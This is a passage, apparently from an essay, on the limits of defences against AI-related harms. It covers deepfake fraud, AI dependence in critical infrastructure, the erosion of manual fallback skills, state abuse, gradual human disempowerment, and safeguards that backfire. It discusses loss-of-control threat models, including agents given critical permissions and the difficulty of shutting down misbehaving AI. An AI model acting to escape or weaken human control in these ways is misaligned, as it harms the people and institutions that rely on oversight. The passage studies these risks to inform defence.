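| Slow loss of human control over institutions | None: there is no intruder to keep out | Partial: drills can reveal over-reliance | Partial: preserves skills, but not people's influence |

The defences work best against unauthorised access and sudden outages, and worst against harm that people have permitted, that the operator causes, or that builds up too slowly for anyone to report an incident.

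### Harm done with permission

In early 2024, AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues on a video call tricked an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong into paying out about $25 million. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems, so a better-protected network would not have helped. The employee might have discovered the fraud by calling a colleague back on a known number.

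Persuasion is harder to defend against, because there may be no false request to check. Bengio and colleagues list measures against manipulation that are mostly education, labels on AI-generated media, corrections and legal liability. These are more the work of schools, publishers and courts than of engineers.

People with legitimate access can do far more damage than a fraudster. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, although he died before trial and some experts doubt the conclusion. Serious insider cases are relatively rare, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of past mistakes written for managers of nuclear sites.

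An AI agent with permission to close valves can close the wrong one without breaking in. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people could create this danger by giving an advanced AI system critical permissions in a high-stakes setting. They might do this because they misjudge the system, accept more risk in return for more useful work, or feel pressure to keep up with competitors.

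Operators may also struggle to see what their agents are doing. In a 2026 survey, 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*. The alliance, an industry body, recommends segmentation, which limits the damage whether an agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. But segmentation can't prevent a mistake in the part of the system the agent is supposed to control.

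### Running infrastructure with AI

Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI through infrastructure to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. A faulty AI model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, but one that helps control a utility might cut off power or water.

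AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator relies on AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout cuts the connection to the data centre, the operator loses the tool just when it is most needed, even if the data centre has its own generators. The operator could guard against this by keeping a copy of the software in the control room, or by having engineers who can restart the grid without it.

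Such failures can happen without an attacker. On the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026, Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed. Crews used manual workarounds, but more than 1,000 flights were delayed, according to Neely (2026) in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*. The workarounds were much better than having no fallback, but they could not match the automated system.

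Neely also cites an economic model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which failed automation lowers output far more than successful automation raises it. If workers become ten times as productive at tasks worth 1% of GDP, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive at the same tasks, output at first falls by 68%. The model assumes that the economy's tasks depend on one another, so a failure in one holds back the rest. A good manual fallback would reduce the loss by giving people another way to do the failed task.

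Few governments know how exposed they are. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute to develop a way to monitor that exposure. The project uses detailed evidence from energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. The researchers are concerned about problems that can grow unnoticed until something fails, such as dependence on a few suppliers, loss of staff skills and faults that spread between connected systems.

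RAND Europe's framework separates how much an operator uses AI, what makes that use fragile, and how well the operator has prepared for trouble. Suppose one water utility uses AI only to forecast demand, while another lets AI run its pumps. The second is more exposed, but the first may be in greater danger if it has nobody left who can plan pumping without the forecast, while the second rehearses manual operation every month. Counting AI systems would not reveal this difference. The framework is still being developed, so it does not yet provide evidence of how fragile British infrastructure is.

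Reliance on AI also makes it harder to switch off a system that misbehaves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that society must be able to survive its own emergency measures, which might include restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure. The public does not know whether existing plans could cope with such measures on a national scale. An official who expects a shutdown to leave hospitals without power or water may wait too long to order it.

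### Losing the skills to take over

Manual fallback needs people who know what to do, and successful automation gives them less practice. If an AI controller fails f times a year, and staff take over successfully a share s of the time, the number of outages a year is

f × (1 − s)

Suppose the controller fails ten times a year and staff, who get plenty of practice, prevent an outage 99% of the time. The plant has an outage about once every ten years. A better controller fails only once a year, but staff are now out of practice and prevent an outage only 80% of the time. The plant then has an outage about once every five years, twice as often as with the less reliable controller.

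The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that skills decline in this way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

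Some skills last longer than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' hands-on flying was mostly still good, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a water crew might remember how to turn a valve but not which one to turn first. A drill that tests only whether the crew can turn valves could make the utility look better prepared than it is.

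Skills can disappear before AI is ready to replace the people who have them. Price (2026) explains in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that people will not pay to train for a job they expect to vanish, and that employers may stop training them. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, advice that looked premature a decade later. There has already been a shortage of programmers who know COBOL, an old language that many government systems still use. When unemployment surged in 2020, American states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep benefits systems running.

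Price proposes a reserve of critical workers, supported by programmes to train people and preserve their knowledge. The reserve could be expensive to maintain but would be useful whether AI arrives quickly, slowly or unreliably. Staff also need to notice when to take over. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether people depend too much on AI. For example, a manager could plant a mistake in an AI system's advice and see whether anyone catches it.

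A gradual loss of skills may never set off an alarm. Suppose a regulator investigates only if the number of people in a region who can run a plant by hand falls by more than 5% in a year. A fall of 3% a year would never prompt an investigation, but after 20 years the number would have fallen by 46%. Comparing each year with a fixed baseline would solve this particular problem with little extra work.

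### Abuse by the people in charge

Hardening protects whoever controls a system, even if they use it to harm others. If a government uses AI to track its critics, better security makes the tracking system harder to interrupt, and spare servers keep it running. A red team hired by that government would look for ways to break into the system without asking whether the government should have it.

The main protection against this kind of abuse has been that rulers need other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. AI could take over much of this work and make surveillance more pervasive, so a state might be able to stop protests before they become effective.

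If an order needs the help of 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of officials needed to five, that chance rises to 77%. This calculation overstates the protection that large numbers give, because fear affects everyone at once and one refusal may not be enough. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army went in without him.

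A two-person rule can provide some of this protection, but only if people can refuse without being punished or replaced. Whether they can depends more on courts, elections and a free press than on the design of the system.

### Losing control slowly

People could lose influence over their institutions even if nobody abuses AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. If AI does most of that work, companies will need fewer workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI will have less reason to listen to citizens. Some oil-rich states that depend little on taxing their citizens are already less responsive to them.

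This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster competitors, which can then use their wealth to influence laws. Fixing one part may also weaken another. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens become more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. Bengio and colleagues describe a related scenario, "passive loss of control", in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they no longer control those decisions.

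Redundancy gives limited protection here. A reserve of trained workers can keep the water running when AI fails, but workers needed only in emergencies have much less bargaining power than those needed every day.

The National's *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* (2026) illustrates the change with an imagined caseworker who receives an AI recommendation with every request. She can accept it in seconds, but if she overrules it, she has to defend a different decision. One day she agrees to refuse someone who missed a deadline while in hospital, because she has stopped noticing when a case needs her judgement. The article suggests rotating staff between roles and naming a person responsible for each important decision. These measures may help an office that wants to keep its staff's judgement, but not one that has decided it no longer needs those staff.

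Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out people's ability to organise and resist. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. That is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, but it is only partly reassuring because Jedlička also thinks major social conflict is possible. Bengio and colleagues call the wider social effects of lost autonomy highly speculative and note that researchers lack methods to measure them.

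Better measurement would help settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. But they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### When the defences cause harm

Adding a defence can make a system less safe. Sagan (2004) made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States was rushing to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains Sagan's reasoning with aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane.

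Suppose that a plane can fly on any one of its n engines, that each has a chance p of stopping, and that each has a chance f of a catastrophic fire. The chance of losing the plane is roughly

pⁿ + n × f

If p is 1% and f is one in 100,000, the risk is about 12 in 100,000 with two engines and 3.1 with three. With four engines it rises to 4, because the extra fire risk outweighs the benefit of another spare. Similarly, every new guard is a potential insider threat. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her.

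Sagan also warned that guards may free-ride on one another, and that managers may take more risks when they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that kept hiring guards without expanding its ability to supervise them. Security improved at first, then declined because of infiltrators, and free riding made this worse. Greater risk-taking did no harm by itself but left the site more vulnerable to an insider. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often these problems occur in practice.

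Whether adding guards improves security depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) changed the penalty to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness. Six guards together are then about 91% effective, or about 99% with a 5% penalty. Bunn adds that a larger force may be braver, because guards who expect to lose will probably run away. He treats Sagan's argument as a useful warning but not as proof that more guards do harm.

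Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and that added safeguards can create new kinds of accident. In 1966, part of a metal lining added for safety broke loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, blocking the coolant and causing a partial meltdown, though nobody was hurt. CrowdStrike's faulty update is a more recent example, because hospitals and airlines had installed the software to protect themselves.

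Security that gets in the way of work also tends to fail. Norman observes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the most dedicated employees will prop open a locked door or write down a complicated password to get their work done. An operator who counts the lock as a layer of protection will overestimate how safe the building is.

Defences against misuse of AI can also expand surveillance. Suppose a company scans the messages of ten million users to find ten who are planning an attack, and the scan is 99% accurate for both attackers and innocent users. It will probably find all ten, but also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Someone then has to read their messages or restrict their accounts. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems which help governments analyse large amounts of data could also enable social control.

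### Where better design has helped

Defenders of these measures reply that good design can manage the side effects, and the evidence for this is fairly strong for some physical hazards. In 1989, an engine in the tail of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back one another up. More than 100 of the 296 people on board died. The manufacturer then added a valve to preserve some hydraulic control after similar damage.

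Organisations can also limit the danger from insiders. Bunn notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow a two-person rule, and that Russia's guard forces for these weapons require three people. Extra guards add potential insiders, but they also make such rules easier to follow. Mock attacks can show whether a force performs better as it grows, although guards who know about the test in advance are unlikely to be careless during it.

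Protection does not always seem to make people more reckless. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths overall. They found no significant sign that drivers took more risks, contrary to Norman's suggestion that people drive faster when they wear seat belts. It is unclear whether AI developers with more safeguards take more risks, for example by releasing more dangerous models.

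Good design can reduce some of the surveillance too. SecureDNA, a free service for screening DNA orders, uses encryption to compare orders with a list of hazards without reading the orders. This protects a customer's research but not the customer's identity, which the supplier still has to check. Messages to an AI model are harder to protect this way because whether a request is dangerous often depends on the whole conversation.
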